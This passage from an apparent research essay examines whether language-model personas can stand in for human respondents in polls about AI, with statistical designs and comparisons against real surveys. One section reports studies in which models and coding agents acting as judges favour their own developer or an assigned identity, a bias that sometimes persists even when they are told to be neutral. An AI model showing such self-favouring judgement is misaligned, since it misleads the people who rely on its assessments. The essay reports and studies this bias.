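*c* · *L*.

If 40% of the public were optimistic about AI and the model gave an optimistic answer 70% of the time, *L* would be 30 points. If *c* were one-third, 50% of the personas would give an optimistic answer, which is 10 points too high.

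The share *c* may also differ between groups. A persona description that mentions losing a job to a chatbot may move the model further from its default than one that gives only an age and a postcode. If the lean carried over to young personas but not to older ones, the sample would show a generation gap that doesn't exist.

In Peng and colleagues' study, the digital twins stayed close to the model's default and gave some pro-technology answers. This suggests that *c* is often well above zero, but the evidence is indirect because most of the study was about other subjects.

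Models' preference for their own developer may carry over less to simulated opinions. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 98% of the matches on its public website. It did so in 53%, close to chance, when used through the API, where it wasn't told what model it was.

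When the researchers then told the model that it was ChatGPT, it favoured "GPT" in 94% of the matches. When they told it that it was Gemini, it did so in less than 1%. Its preference between OpenAI and Google reversed in the same way. Models told that they were Kingo, an invented AI, even came to prefer Kingo and its invented developer. The preference therefore depended on the identity given in the prompt rather than on which company had built the model.

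A persona also gives the model an identity. If the same mechanism applies, the instruction "You are a 61-year-old woman in Ohio" would replace the identity of an AI assistant and remove the reason for favouring its developer. This is an optimistic guess, since Lehr and colleagues assigned only the identities of AI systems. Some newer models may also identify their developer without being told. In tests by Betley and colleagues, for example, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it worked for Anthropic.

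Changing the model's identity would do less to reduce a lean towards AI as a subject. A model that associates AI with high salaries because of its training text may do so whether it answers as an assistant or as a nurse. The simulated nurse's view of AI could be too favourable even if some of her other views were accurate. Bo and colleagues (2026) did not vary personas, so their results do not show whether GPT-5 would express as much trust in algorithms when simulating a retired miner as it does when answering as itself.

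Telling a model to be impartial does not reliably remove its bias. When Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" to several tests with job candidates and software, 64.9% of answers still favoured the model's assigned identity, compared with 65.6% across the full set of tests. Betley and colleagues had coding agents judge answers labelled with the names of different models. Asking for a fair assessment removed the bias of Anthropic's agent but not of OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load only the columns containing the questions and answers removed it from both.

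### Experiments that isolate a lean

One design replaces AI with another technology. Personas that are too favourable to AI may be too favourable to every invention, so researchers can ask people and personas the same question about AI and about, say, nuclear power. The lean towards AI in particular is

(simulated AI − human AI) − (simulated nuclear − human nuclear).

Suppose 40% of personas and 20% of people expect AI to do more good than harm, while 65% of personas and 55% of people expect the same of nuclear power. The personas are 20 points too positive about AI and 10 points too positive about nuclear power, so 10 points are specific to AI. Trabelsi and colleagues used the same calculation when they subtracted the 3.5% error for ordinary jobs from the 11.0% error for AI jobs.

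The experiment needs the human answers because, without them, the model would seem biased against AI for rating it 25 points below nuclear power, when people rate it 35 points below, an even larger gap. A familiar technology with fixed party positions may be easier to simulate than AI, so it would be safer to compare AI with several technologies, including at least one that is new and little known.

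Researchers can test whether post-training causes a lean by giving the same personas and questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it. If both are 10 points too favourable to AI, the lean more likely comes from the training text. If only the assistant is too favourable, post-training probably created the lean. If the base model is 3 points too favourable and the assistant is 15 points too favourable, post-training probably amplified it.

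Base models often give replies that fit none of the options, so researchers should make both the base model and the assistant choose a valid one. They should also compare the probabilities of the answers, because an assistant that always gives its most likely answer can make a slight preference look strong. They should check for stock phrases separately, for example by asking for a short explanation with each answer and counting how many explanations mention being a language model.

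A third design changes the developer. Suppose models from companies A and B simulate the public's support for strict rules on each company:

| | Rules for company A | Rules for company B |
|---|---|---|
| Model made by A | 60% | 75% |
| Model made by B | 80% | 75% |

The model made by A shows 15 points less support for rules on A than for rules on B, and the model made by B shows 5 points less support for rules on B than for rules on A. Together they favour their own developers by 20 points, but a reader can't tell from the table how much each model contributes, because the public may really want stricter rules for one of the companies. Human answers would settle the question. So would answers from models made by at least one more company, provided that each model treats all its developer's rivals alike. Finke and Casper made roughly that assumption about their seven models.

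None of these designs measures how much of a model's lean carries over to its personas. The most direct way to measure this would be to train one copy of a model on favourable articles about AI and another on critical ones, then have both simulate the same thousand people. If the copies' own answers differ by 40 points and their personas' answers by 10, then *c* is one-quarter. Comparing existing models with different opinions of AI would be easier, but they also differ in size, age and training data, any of which could change the personas' answers.

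## Simulated and human answers compared on questions about AI

The most direct way to test silicon sampling on opinions about AI is to put the same questions to people and to synthetic versions of those people, but few studies have done this. One compares simulated and human opinions on facial recognition, and a handful of the 19 digital-twin studies by Peng and colleagues deal with hiring algorithms, online tracking, recommendation systems and AI-generated ideas. All of these concern particular uses of technology, and none covers the risk of catastrophe, trust in AI companies or licences for powerful models.

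Pollsters have so far added little evidence on questions about AI. Pew said in May 2026 that it does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). The faults Pew found in its own later experiment were not specific to questions about AI. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) tested questions on Trump approval, the vote for Congress and immigration.

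### Facial recognition in four countries

Ma (2025), in *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, started from a survey that Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel published in 2021. The survey has usable answers from 6,076 people: 1,629 in China, 1,537 in Germany, 1,512 in the United Kingdom and 1,398 in the United States. Respondents rated their acceptance of facial recognition in general, in public and in the private sphere, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly accept).

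In February 2025, Ma had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 answer these questions as each of the 6,076 people. One version of the persona listed age, gender, income, education, minority status and whether the person lived in a rural or urban area. Another left these out and described the person's experience and views of the technology, such as how often they used it and whether they found it efficient and reliable. A third included both sets of details.

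Ma measured how many steps each persona's answer was from the person's. The second measure was a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that punishes an error of two steps four times as much as an error of one. It equals

2*c*/(*s*² + *t*² + *d*²),

where *c* is the covariance between people's answers and their personas', *s* and *t* are the two standard deviations, and *d* is the difference between the two averages. The ranges below cover all three models and all three questions.

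| What the persona contained | Average error, in steps | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 0.90 to 1.73 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Experience and views of the technology | 0.75 to 1.12 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Both | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.37 to 0.45 |

When personas included only demographic traits, their answers were almost unrelated to those of the people they represented. The largest error, 1.73 steps, came from Claude on the question about use in the private sphere. If people had spread their answers evenly over the five options, always choosing the middle one would have given an error of only 1.2 steps, so Claude's personas probably clustered far from most people's answers. GPT-4o's error on the same question, with the same traits, was 1.14. When personas contain so little information, the result depends heavily on the default answer of the model the researcher uses.

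Adding people's views of the technology to the personas helped a lot, but those views are close to the answer itself. Someone who calls facial recognition efficient, useful at airports and more reliable than other methods will usually accept it. Researchers also have to survey people to learn these views, and could ask about acceptance in the same questionnaire. Even with the best personas, the simulated answers were off by 0.79 to 0.95 steps. Always choosing the middle option would do about as well if 40% of people chose it, 20% chose each option next to it and 10% chose each extreme. Ma reports no such baseline. The kappa scores do show that answers simulated with the fuller personas partly distinguished supporters from opponents, which a constant answer cannot do.

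Neither measure shows whether the personas were too favourable or too hostile to facial recognition, because the average error ignores direction and the kappa squares *d*. Ma also leaves a comparison of the four countries to later work. The personas might match real answers poorly in that comparison, because neither the list of traits nor the published example prompt names the person's country. A German and a Chinese graduate of the same age could have had identical demographic personas.

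Ma concludes that the method captures general patterns of opinion well enough for the early stages of research. This may be true, but the study measured agreement with individuals and did not report how close the overall simulated percentages were to the human ones.

### Hiring by algorithm

The digital twins in the mega-study had far more detailed descriptions than Ma's personas. In one study, 999 Americans and their twins, played by GPT-4.1, each read four job postings. An algorithm screened the applications for two of the jobs, picked at random, and human staff screened them for the other two. Participants then rated eight statements about each job from 1 to 7. The averages in this table are calculated from the published overall averages and effects of the algorithm.

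| Statement | People, human screening | People, algorithm | Twins, human screening | Twins, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring policies are fair and unbiased | 5.03 | 4.73 | 4.61 | 4.57 |
| The process will identify the top applicants | 5.22 | 4.89 | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| I will receive clear communication | 5.03 | 4.76 | 4.81 | 4.78 |
| The firm fosters social interaction | 4.91 | 4.32 | 4.10 | 4.01 |
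| I would apply | 3.40 | 3.29 | 3.52 | 3.45 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins were less averse to hiring algorithms than people were. The algorithm cost an employer 0.30 points on fairness among people and 0.04 among twins. But the twins also rated algorithmic hiring as slightly less fair than people did, by 0.16 points. They come out as friendlier to algorithms only because they were harsher still on human recruiters, by 0.42 points. Comparing the two gaps, as one would compare AI with nuclear power to isolate a lean, gives

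−0.16 − (−0.42) = 0.26 points towards the algorithm.

The error a client would see therefore depends on the question. A simulated poll about the fairness of algorithmic hiring would make the public look a little more critical than it is, while a simulated experiment on whether job seekers mind being screened by an algorithm would suggest that they hardly care.

The twins' weak reaction could mean that the model doesn't treat algorithms as objectionable, or that it gave little weight to one line in a long job posting. Twins also reacted less than people in another of the 19 studies, which asked participants to imagine situations such as a colleague missing a deadline. Changing the scenario moved people's ratings by 0.59 points and twins' by 0.43, about three-quarters as much. On the fairness of algorithms, the twins' reaction was only about an eighth of the human one. A general tendency to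 react less is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The result fits better with Bo and colleagues' finding that newer models, when answering as themselves, showed about equal trust in algorithms and human experts.

### Tracking and recommendations

In another study, about 1,200 people rated how much an advertising practice violated their privacy, on a scale starting at 1 for "not at all". Each person, and later that person's twin, rated one of six practices, none of which mentioned AI.

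| Practice | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| No ads and no tracking | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Untargeted ads | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Ads chosen without past browsing data | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| Ads aimed at a group, with data kept on the user's device | 4.67 | 2.71 |
| Ads aimed at the individual, with data kept on the user's device | 4.46 | 2.82 |
| Ads aimed at the individual, with tracking across websites | 5.47 | 4.60 |

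The twins were less troubled than the human respondents by every practice, which is the clearest pro-technology error in the mega-study. However, all 604 twins who judged the first three practices answered 1 ("not at all"), which is arguably the correct answer when nobody tracks or targets anyone. The human average of 1.74 is harder to explain. People may have brought a general unease about online advertising to the question.

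The twins also gave more credit to technical safeguards than people did. Moving from tracking across websites to group-level ads with data kept on the device reduced the perceived violation by 0.80 points among people and 1.89 among twins. A company that relied on twins to test a privacy feature would greatly overestimate how much it reassures customers.

On questions about recommendation systems, the twins answered correctly more often than people and asked for many more controls. Of the 234 people who answered about TikTok, 90.2% correctly said that it bases its recommendations on past behaviour, compared with 99.6% of their twins. Asked to tick the controls they would like over the recommendations, people ticked 2.0 on average and twins 4.9. The figures for Netflix were almost the same. Verasight found the opposite error on questions that allowed several answers, where its model never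 selected many of the options, so the direction of the error on such questions is hard to predict.

This result is hard to call pro-technology. A ministry relying on a silicon sample that behaved like these twins would conclude that the public wants much more control over algorithms than it does. Peng and colleagues reconcile the result with the other findings by saying that the twins view technology as a safe tool under human control.

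The paper also lists the twins' lower reported use of platforms as a sign of this outlook. Most people reported using TikTok for a few hours a month or a week, but 51.3% of the twins answered that they never use it. The twins' TikTok answers also contradict each other. Since 78.2% of the same twins answered that they rate videos on TikTok to influence their recommendations, at least 29% must have given both answers. For Netflix, the paper's summary says the twins reported less use than people did, but its appendix says they reported more.

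### Ideas from people and from AI

One study did mention AI to participants. It used 400 ideas for apps that help people live more healthily, half written by people and half by digital twins. 1,174 people and their twins each rated the creativity of 20 ideas, all from the same source, on a five-point scale. Some participants knew nothing about the source, others knew that all their ideas came from either people or AI but not which, and a third group knew the source. The averages here are calculated from the published regression.

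| Raters | Human ideas, unlabelled | AI ideas, unlabelled | Human ideas, labelled | AI ideas, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.20 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 3.30 |
| Twins | 3.31 | 3.21 | 3.26 | 3.18 |

People preferred the AI's ideas and the twins preferred the human ones, whether or not they knew the source. The twins therefore erred by favoring AI less than people did. Laurito and colleagues found the reverse when GPT-4 chose between product descriptions.

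Peng and colleagues instead emphasise how ratings changed when raters learned about the ideas' sources. They report that people showed AI aversion and twins showed human aversion, since each group then rated the other's ideas lower. These effects are very small. People rated AI ideas 0.07 points lower when they knew only that the ideas might come from AI, and a statistically insignificant 0.02 lower when they knew the ideas were AI-generated. The twins rated human ideas 0.07 points lower in the first case and 0.05 lower in the second, though the second result was not significant by the usual standard. These results are a weak basis for predicting that synthetic respondents will favour AI over people.

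The twins' ratings were no use for choosing between ideas either. For human ideas, the correlation between the twins' average ratings and people's average ratings was 0.11, which could have been due to chance.

### How twins can rank people well and still miss the average

Across the whole mega-study, correlations between people and their twins tended to be higher for outcomes about technology, although the twins' average answers to such questions were often far from the people's. On the TikTok question about rating videos, for example, 124 of the 234 people (53.0%) said they rated videos to influence what they would see next, compared with 183 of the twins (78.2%). The correlation was still 0.56, nearly three times the mega-study's average.

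Together, these figures and the published significance test imply that the twins of all 124 people who said yes also said yes, as did the twins of 59 of the 110 people who said no.

| | Twin said yes | Twin said no |
|---|---|---|
| Person said yes | 124 | 0 |
| Person said no | 59 | 51 |

Whenever a twin answered "no", the person it simulated had also answered "no", so every error was a twin answering "yes" for someone who had said "no". These errors raised the share of "yes" answers by 25 points, from 53.0% among people to 78.2% among twins. The correlation is still high because the twins' "no" answers were always correct, and 0.56 is the highest value mathematically possible with those two percentages.

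The same ceiling explains a much worse result for Netflix, a correlation of only 0.08. On that question, 54.3% of people and all but two of the 392 twins said yes, and 0.08 is also about the highest correlation those proportions allow. When nearly all the twins give the same answer, their answers can carry almost no information about individuals, however well the model would otherwise have ranked them.

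Correlations for technology are higher on average, but they vary widely between studies. In the privacy study, they were between −0.07 and 0.09 for the three practices where they could be calculated. The twins' answers still put the practices in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A client could therefore use them to learn which practice annoys the public most, but not who is annoyed or how much.

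### Whether the errors favour AI

The paper's list of pro-technology results also includes a study of a technology other than AI, in which the twins responded less favorably than people did. The study tested whether a digital passport, a public record of ownership based on blockchain, made a luxury sweater seem more valuable once many other people were wearing it. The passport raised people's guesses of the sweater's price by about 28% but had no significant effect on the twins' guesses. It also lowered the twins' rating of the sweater's status by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, while people's rating rose slightly.

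The table puts these results beside Ma's. Some human samples are smaller than the whole study because only part of it answered that question.

| Topic | Model | Human sample | Simulated answers compared with people's | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of facial recognition | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 | 6,076 in four countries | Off by 0.79 to 0.95 steps out of a possible 4, with the fullest personas | Not reported |
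| Fairness of hiring by algorithm | GPT-4.1 | 999 Americans | 0.16 points lower, but the penalty for using an algorithm was 0.04 instead of 0.30 | Against algorithms in the rating, towards them in the comparison |
| Privacy violation by tracking across websites | GPT-4.1 | 194 Americans | 0.87 points lower | Towards the technology |
| Number of controls wanted over TikTok | GPT-4.1 | 234 Americans | 4.9 instead of 2.0 | Towards more user control |
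| Creativity of labelled AI ideas, relative to human ones | GPT-4.1 | 1,174 Americans in all conditions | 0.07 points below human ideas instead of 0.09 above | Against AI |
| Status of a sweater with a digital passport | GPT-4.1 | 600 Americans | Passport lowered status by 0.4 points instead of raising it by 0.1 | Against the technology |

The errors do not consistently favor AI. If GPT-4.1 were simply biased in favor of technology, its twins should have rated the digital passport and the AI's ideas highly and been content to keep TikTok's algorithm as it was.

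A better explanation for most of the table is that the twins answered like a well-informed person who takes the description at face value. Such a person sees no privacy violation where there is no tracking, knows how recommendations work and wants every useful control available. They would also see little reason to think worse of an employer for using software to sort applications. Peng and colleagues found this hyper-rationality on other topics too, and it makes the twins look pro-technology wherever people's objections rest on a feeling rather than a stated fact. The hiring study supports this reading. The algorithm most affected how sociable the firm seemed to people, which the posting didn't settle, and that is also where the twins' reaction fell furthest short of people's.

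The explanation does not account for some results, including the sweater's loss of status. It also rests on one model from 2025 and on studies not designed to separate a lean towards AI from other errors. If it is right, polls about AI that use synthetic respondents risk understating any objection that a well-informed person could answer, and may also overstate worries that experts share.

Researchers probably can't correct such errors by using their own judgement. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics, managers and students, to predict the size of five effects from the mega-study, including those on privacy and creativity. The uncertainty range around the average prediction included the true effect on people in all five cases, but the effect on twins in only two.

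### The nearest evidence on AI policy

For the ministry with a draft licensing law, the closest result in the mega-study is about hidden charges such as hotel resort fees. Four hundred Americans and their simulated twins rated their support for government regulation of pricing from 1 to 7. The twins' support was about 0.4 points higher and depended much more on ideology. With each step from very liberal to very conservative on a five-point scale, support fell by 0.44 points among people and 0.97 among twins. If the same happened with AI, the simulation would overstate both public support for a licence and the ideological divide over it.

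A model can also produce a large partisan gap on technology in the wrong direction. Verasight asked how often people unplug from all digital devices for at least an hour. Among real respondents, 39% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans did so at least a few times a week. Among synthetic respondents, the figures were 31% and 5%, respectively.

Good results on political questions don't rule this out. Of the set-ups Morris and colleagues tried in 2025, the one that came closest on the vote for Congress, within a point, was the least accurate on Trump approval. A researcher who picks a set-up because it matched an election therefore has no reason to expect it to be the best one for questions about AI.

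Studying trade-offs such as safety against innovation calls for conjoint experiments like Lundgren and Tallberg's. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic respondents can take part in such experiments. They repeated six published studies with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave each persona the demographic traits and choices of a real participant. The studies covered climate migration, climate agreements, immigration, housing, the gender of candidates and women in politics, but not AI.

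The personas often chose each feature about as frequently as people did, and sometimes got the direction of a preference right. They were poor at predicting the exact size of a preference, differences between groups and individual choices, and results varied by model. Hung and colleagues regard even the good results as an upper limit because of possible leakage. A simulation of Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment might therefore correctly show that people prefer safety to innovation, but it would be much less likely to show how modest that preference is or how it differs between countries.

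## Combining simulated answers with human ones

If a simulation gets the direction of public opinion right but its size wrong, adding real respondents will help correct the error, but adding synthetic ones will not. A few hundred real respondents may be enough, though once researchers have their answers, the simulation usually adds little.

### How many people a simulation is worth

Suppose a share *p* of the public would say yes to a question, and the model's personas say yes *b* too often or too rarely. With *k* synthetic respondents, the average squared error is

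*b*² + *v*/*k*,

where *v* is the variance of the simulated answers. More respondents reduce *v*/*k* but leave *b*² as it is. A random sample of *n* people has no such bias, and its average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Even an unlimited number of synthetic respondents is therefore only as accurate as a random sample of

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*b*²

people. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.2304. A simulation that missed this figure by 12 points would be worth 0.2304/0.0144 = 16 people, and one that missed it by 4 points would be worth 144. On the ministry's licensing question, an error of 9 points would make the simulation worth about 30 people.

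Real polls don't live up to this ideal either. In Verasight's test on the Senate elections, the typical error on the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic samples and 6.4 for the polling averages. The error on one party's share is about half of that, so in a close race the formula gives 145 voters for the simulation and 244 for the polls. Polling averages usually combine far more interviews than that, so they must have errors that more interviews would not remove. (Some voters may also have changed their minds in the five weeks before the election.)

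The formula requires *b*, which nobody knows before asking people. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate how many respondents a model is worth by using older questions that people have already answered. They calculate a margin of error from a few synthetic answers to each question and check how often the human average falls inside it. They then add synthetic answers until the margins become so narrow that they miss the human average too often. On 385 Pew questions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, no model was worth much more than 20 pupils.

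A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points. Reporting that margin with a simulated percentage is more honest than reporting the 0.3 points suggested by 100,000 synthetic respondents. But the 13-point margin applies only if the new question resembles the old ones, and a question about licensing AI models may be harder to simulate than the average Pew question.

### Correcting the model with a few hundred people

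Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small human sample to correct a large number of predictions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain how it applies to language models. Researchers call a study that plans for both kinds of respondent a mixed-subjects design. An invented poll for the ministry would go as follows:

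1. The ministry asks 500 randomly chosen people whether the government should license powerful AI models, and 65% say yes.
2. A model predicts the answer of each of these 500 people from a description, without seeing what they said. It predicts that 79% will say yes.
3. The average human-minus-model error is 65 − 79 = −14 points.
4. The model predicts the answers of 20,000 other people from the same population, whom the ministry describes in the same way but does not interview. It predicts 80%.
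5. The ministry adds the error to this figure and gets 80 − 14 = 66%.

The sum can be reordered as 65 + (80 − 79) = 66 to show the model's contribution. The model predicts slightly less support among the 500 people than in the population, so the estimate rises by a point. If the model overstated everyone's support by another 10 points, its figures would be 90% and 89%, and the result would still be 66%. A pro-AI lean that shifts all personas equally therefore cancels out. A model that predicted "yes" for everyone would leave the estimate at 65%, since both figures would be 100%.

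Moving the estimate by a full point is too much if the model is bad at telling supporters from opponents. The usual version of the method therefore gives the adjustment a weight, λ:

estimate = human average − λ · (model's average for the 500 − model's average for the 20,000).

Let σ be the standard deviation of the human answers, *s* that of the predictions and *r* the correlation between them. If the larger group is very large, the variance of the estimate is

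(σ² − 2λ*r*σ*s* + λ²*s*²)/*n*.

The variance is smallest when λ = *r*σ/*s*, where it equals σ²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. A poll without the model would need *n*/(1 − *r*²) people to reach the same variance, so the model increases the effective sample size by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *r*²).

| Correlation between people and predictions | What 500 interviews are worth, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.145 | 511 |
| 0.2 | 521 |
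| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

The first two rows match the average correlations that Peng and colleagues found for demographic personas and for digital twins. With a correlation of 0.2, the best λ in the ministry's poll is 0.23. The estimate becomes 65.2%, and the margin of error falls from 4.2 to 4.1 points. With the full adjustment, the margin would rise to 5 points, the same as from about 356 interviews without the model, so a poorly chosen λ can be worse than ignoring the model. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) sets λ separately for each question, which is sensible when the correlation can be 0.56 for a question about TikTok and 0.08 for the same question about Netflix.

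The gain shrinks further if the pollster already weights the sample by age, education and party. Weighting also corrects for having too few people from some of these groups, so a model given only those traits adds little. Twins built from hundreds of a person's earlier answers contain more information, but the ministry would need those answers for all 20,000 people.

Real studies have gained somewhat more than a correlation of 0.2 would allow. In an experiment on moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones, and the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) started from 100 human answers in two large social surveys and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. Both results imply a correlation of about 0.35.

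Better models and fine-tuning could raise the correlation, but only so far, because people don't always give the same answer twice. For now the saving is small. Interviews cost tens of dollars each, so the 21 that the ministry gains are worth several hundred dollars. The 20,500 predictions would cost about $100 at the half-cent per synthetic respondent that Lam and colleagues paid for fast sampling.

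### When the correction goes wrong

The method assumes that the interviewed people and the larger group come from the same population, or that the researcher knows how to weight one to match the other. The model also must not have learned from the answers it predicts. If these conditions hold and the human sample is large enough, the estimate is right on average even if the model predicts poorly. Any single estimate can still be off by chance, as in an ordinary poll.

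An old human sample violates the first condition. In January 2026, 39% of Americans called data centres mostly bad for the environment, and by August 54% did. A ministry that used January's interviews to correct its model in August would get an estimate of about 39% with a small margin of error, but that estimate would be about 15 points too low.

An opt-in sample can make a good simulation worse. Suppose 63% of the public are enthusiastic about chatbots and a model predicts 65%. If the human answers come from an online panel in which 77% are enthusiastic, the correction moves the estimate to about 77%, increasing the error from 2 points to 14. The method corrects the model to match the sample, even if the sample doesn't match the public. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension for such samples that also models who takes part. It works if either the model of participation or the predictions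 are right, but a researcher who doesn't know how many panel members use chatbots may get neither right.

Small groups remain hard to study. If 25 of the ministry's 500 respondents are unemployed, the correction for unemployed people is based on 25 answers and has a margin of error of about 20 points. The synthetic respondents cannot make up for that unless the model predicts individual unemployed people's answers very well.

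A correction for one question also doesn't carry over to the next. Many studies show that a model matches people on some questions and then rely on it for others. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic and accept it for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis. Even a highly accurate model can give misleading results, because its errors can be related to the trait under study. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When the researchers used its labels in a regression as if they were human ones, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

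### Pretesting questions and planning experiments

Simulations may be more useful for testing a survey before it runs than for replacing it. Researchers can have simulated respondents fill in a draft questionnaire hundreds of times to find errors, such as people who have never used a chatbot still being asked which one is their favourite.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* tested a more ambitious use, choosing between draft questions. The researchers worked with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of the city and surrounding county. For each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's traits and 258 earlier answers, then had it answer 22 questions from the 2026 questionnaire. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before any of that year's 1,161 respondents had answered. None of the questions was about AI.

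| What the simulation ranked the questions by | Rank correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 |

The results for variance and ideology failed the registered tests. Ideology was a hard case because liberals and conservatives in Baltimore hardly differed on these questions, and even two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35. The employment result passed only after the researchers fixed a coding error that had discarded valid simulated answers.

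The simulated percentages were poor even though the rankings were good. The simulated and human answers differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the synthetic respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of the human ones. Only 4% of the synthetic respondents said they knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of the human ones.

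A ministry with 60 draft questions about AI and room for 20 could use such a ranking to drop those that nearly everybody would answer the same way. It should be more careful with questions meant to divide liberals from conservatives or to measure how much people know about AI. The study did not test whether researchers who use the rankings write better questionnaires, or whether a pilot with 50 people would have worked just as well.

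Simulated answers can also help plan experiments. A campaign could try 100 messages about AI on synthetic respondents and test only the most promising ones on people. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate". They also report on a replication of 156 psychology and management studies using simulated participants. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

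Suppose 10 of the campaign's 100 messages work. At those rates, the simulation would pick out 8 of the 10, along with 75 of the 90 that don't work. About one in ten of the selected messages would work, the same as if the campaign had chosen at random. Ranking the messages by the size of their simulated effects should work better than selecting those with statistically significant effects, since Hewitt and colleagues found a high correlation between predicted and real effects. Either way, the campaign still has to test the selected messages on people.

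### Checks that need few or no interviews

Some faults in simulated answers can be found without a large human sample. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes checking whether a model's answers for different groups are consistent with each other. If the model's average rating of a claim's harmfulness is 2 out of 6 when it answers as men and 4 when it answers as women, its average when it answers as an average person must lie between 2 and 4, so a 5 would be inconsistent. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the model's averages for every claim on a topic.

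Another check is whether the gaps between groups match what researchers already know. For example, men and women should agree that the statement "A circle is round" is harmless but differ over some claims about abortion.

The researchers ran both checks on nine models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, with claims that fact-checkers might review. On four divisive topics, they tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The average fell between the two groups for at least 80% of claims in only 12 of them, and a stable mix of men and women was plausible in 19. GPT-3.5 produced gender gaps even on the harmless statements, while GPT-4 produced no significant gap even on abortion. None of the nine models passed the whole assessment.

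The checks would be easy to adapt to questions about AI. A researcher could have a model answer as Republicans, Democrats, independents and an average adult, and see whether the average adult's answers fall within the range of the three groups. Based on Pew's 2025 data, the simulated Republicans and Democrats should agree on concern about AI in daily life, and based on AP-NORC's, they should differ by about 22 points on the pace of AI. Failing these checks is a good reason to stop, but passing them proves little, because a model can be consistent about opinions that nobody holds.

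### A forecast or a measurement

If the ministry skips the interviews and reports only the model's 80%, it has asked no one about licences, and the figure is a forecast of what a poll would find. Recht points out that an election forecast predicts a count of ballots that will eventually exist, whereas the share of people who support a policy is a much vaguer quantity. He adds that a century after the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about public opinion, we still have no satisfactory account of what measuring it means.

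Pollsters already estimate opinion in places where they have interviewed few people by combining survey answers with census figures in a statistical model. Defenders of silicon sampling can argue that if those estimates count as knowledge of public opinion, estimates from a better model might too. Rothschild and colleagues see the resemblance, but note that the older technique has explicit assumptions and starts from human answers to the question, while a language model may extrapolate in ways nobody can inspect.

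Simulation also has clear advantages for some studies. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* lists long interviews and the chance to ask extra questions later. Neumann and colleagues mention research that would expose people to harmful material or reveal trade secrets. An AI company could face both problems if it wanted to know how the public would react to a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

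Critics mainly object that a model's answer is, at best, an approximation of what someone might say. Rothschild and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed when, if ever, such answers can substitute for human ones. 50+1, a website that averages polls, leaves out synthetic ones because averaging relies on each poll having a finite number of real respondents and on different pollsters making partly different mistakes. Language models seem to share more of their mistakes than pollsters do, since combining GPT with Claude barely improved Verasight's simulation.

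The critics have the better case on new questions about AI policy. A model can help a ministry guess what the public thinks about licences, and the guess may be very accurate, but the ministry can only find out by asking people. Forecasters also need new polls to learn from because opinion about AI can change quickly. Views on how data centres affect the quality of life nearby shifted by 19 points in seven months. If clients stopped paying for polls because simulations were cheaper, later models would have less data to learn from and nobody could measure their errors.

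### Professional rules

Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended their ethics code in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), respondents are human beings, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. Researchers must label any AI-generated cases in a study, describe how they produced them and state how many human responses they collected. The ministry would therefore have to report 500 responses rather than 20,500.

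AAPOR's code allows synthetic respondents as long as researchers disclose them. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow the code, but only its members pledge to do so, and a start-up that has not joined can still sell polls with no human respondents.

Pew Research Center is stricter and does not publish synthetic opinion. It does let researchers use AI to write code and to sort people's written answers into categories, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. Kennedy says Pew's experiments with synthetic respondents were "for experimental learning only, not for reporting".

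### When AI companies' models report on AI companies

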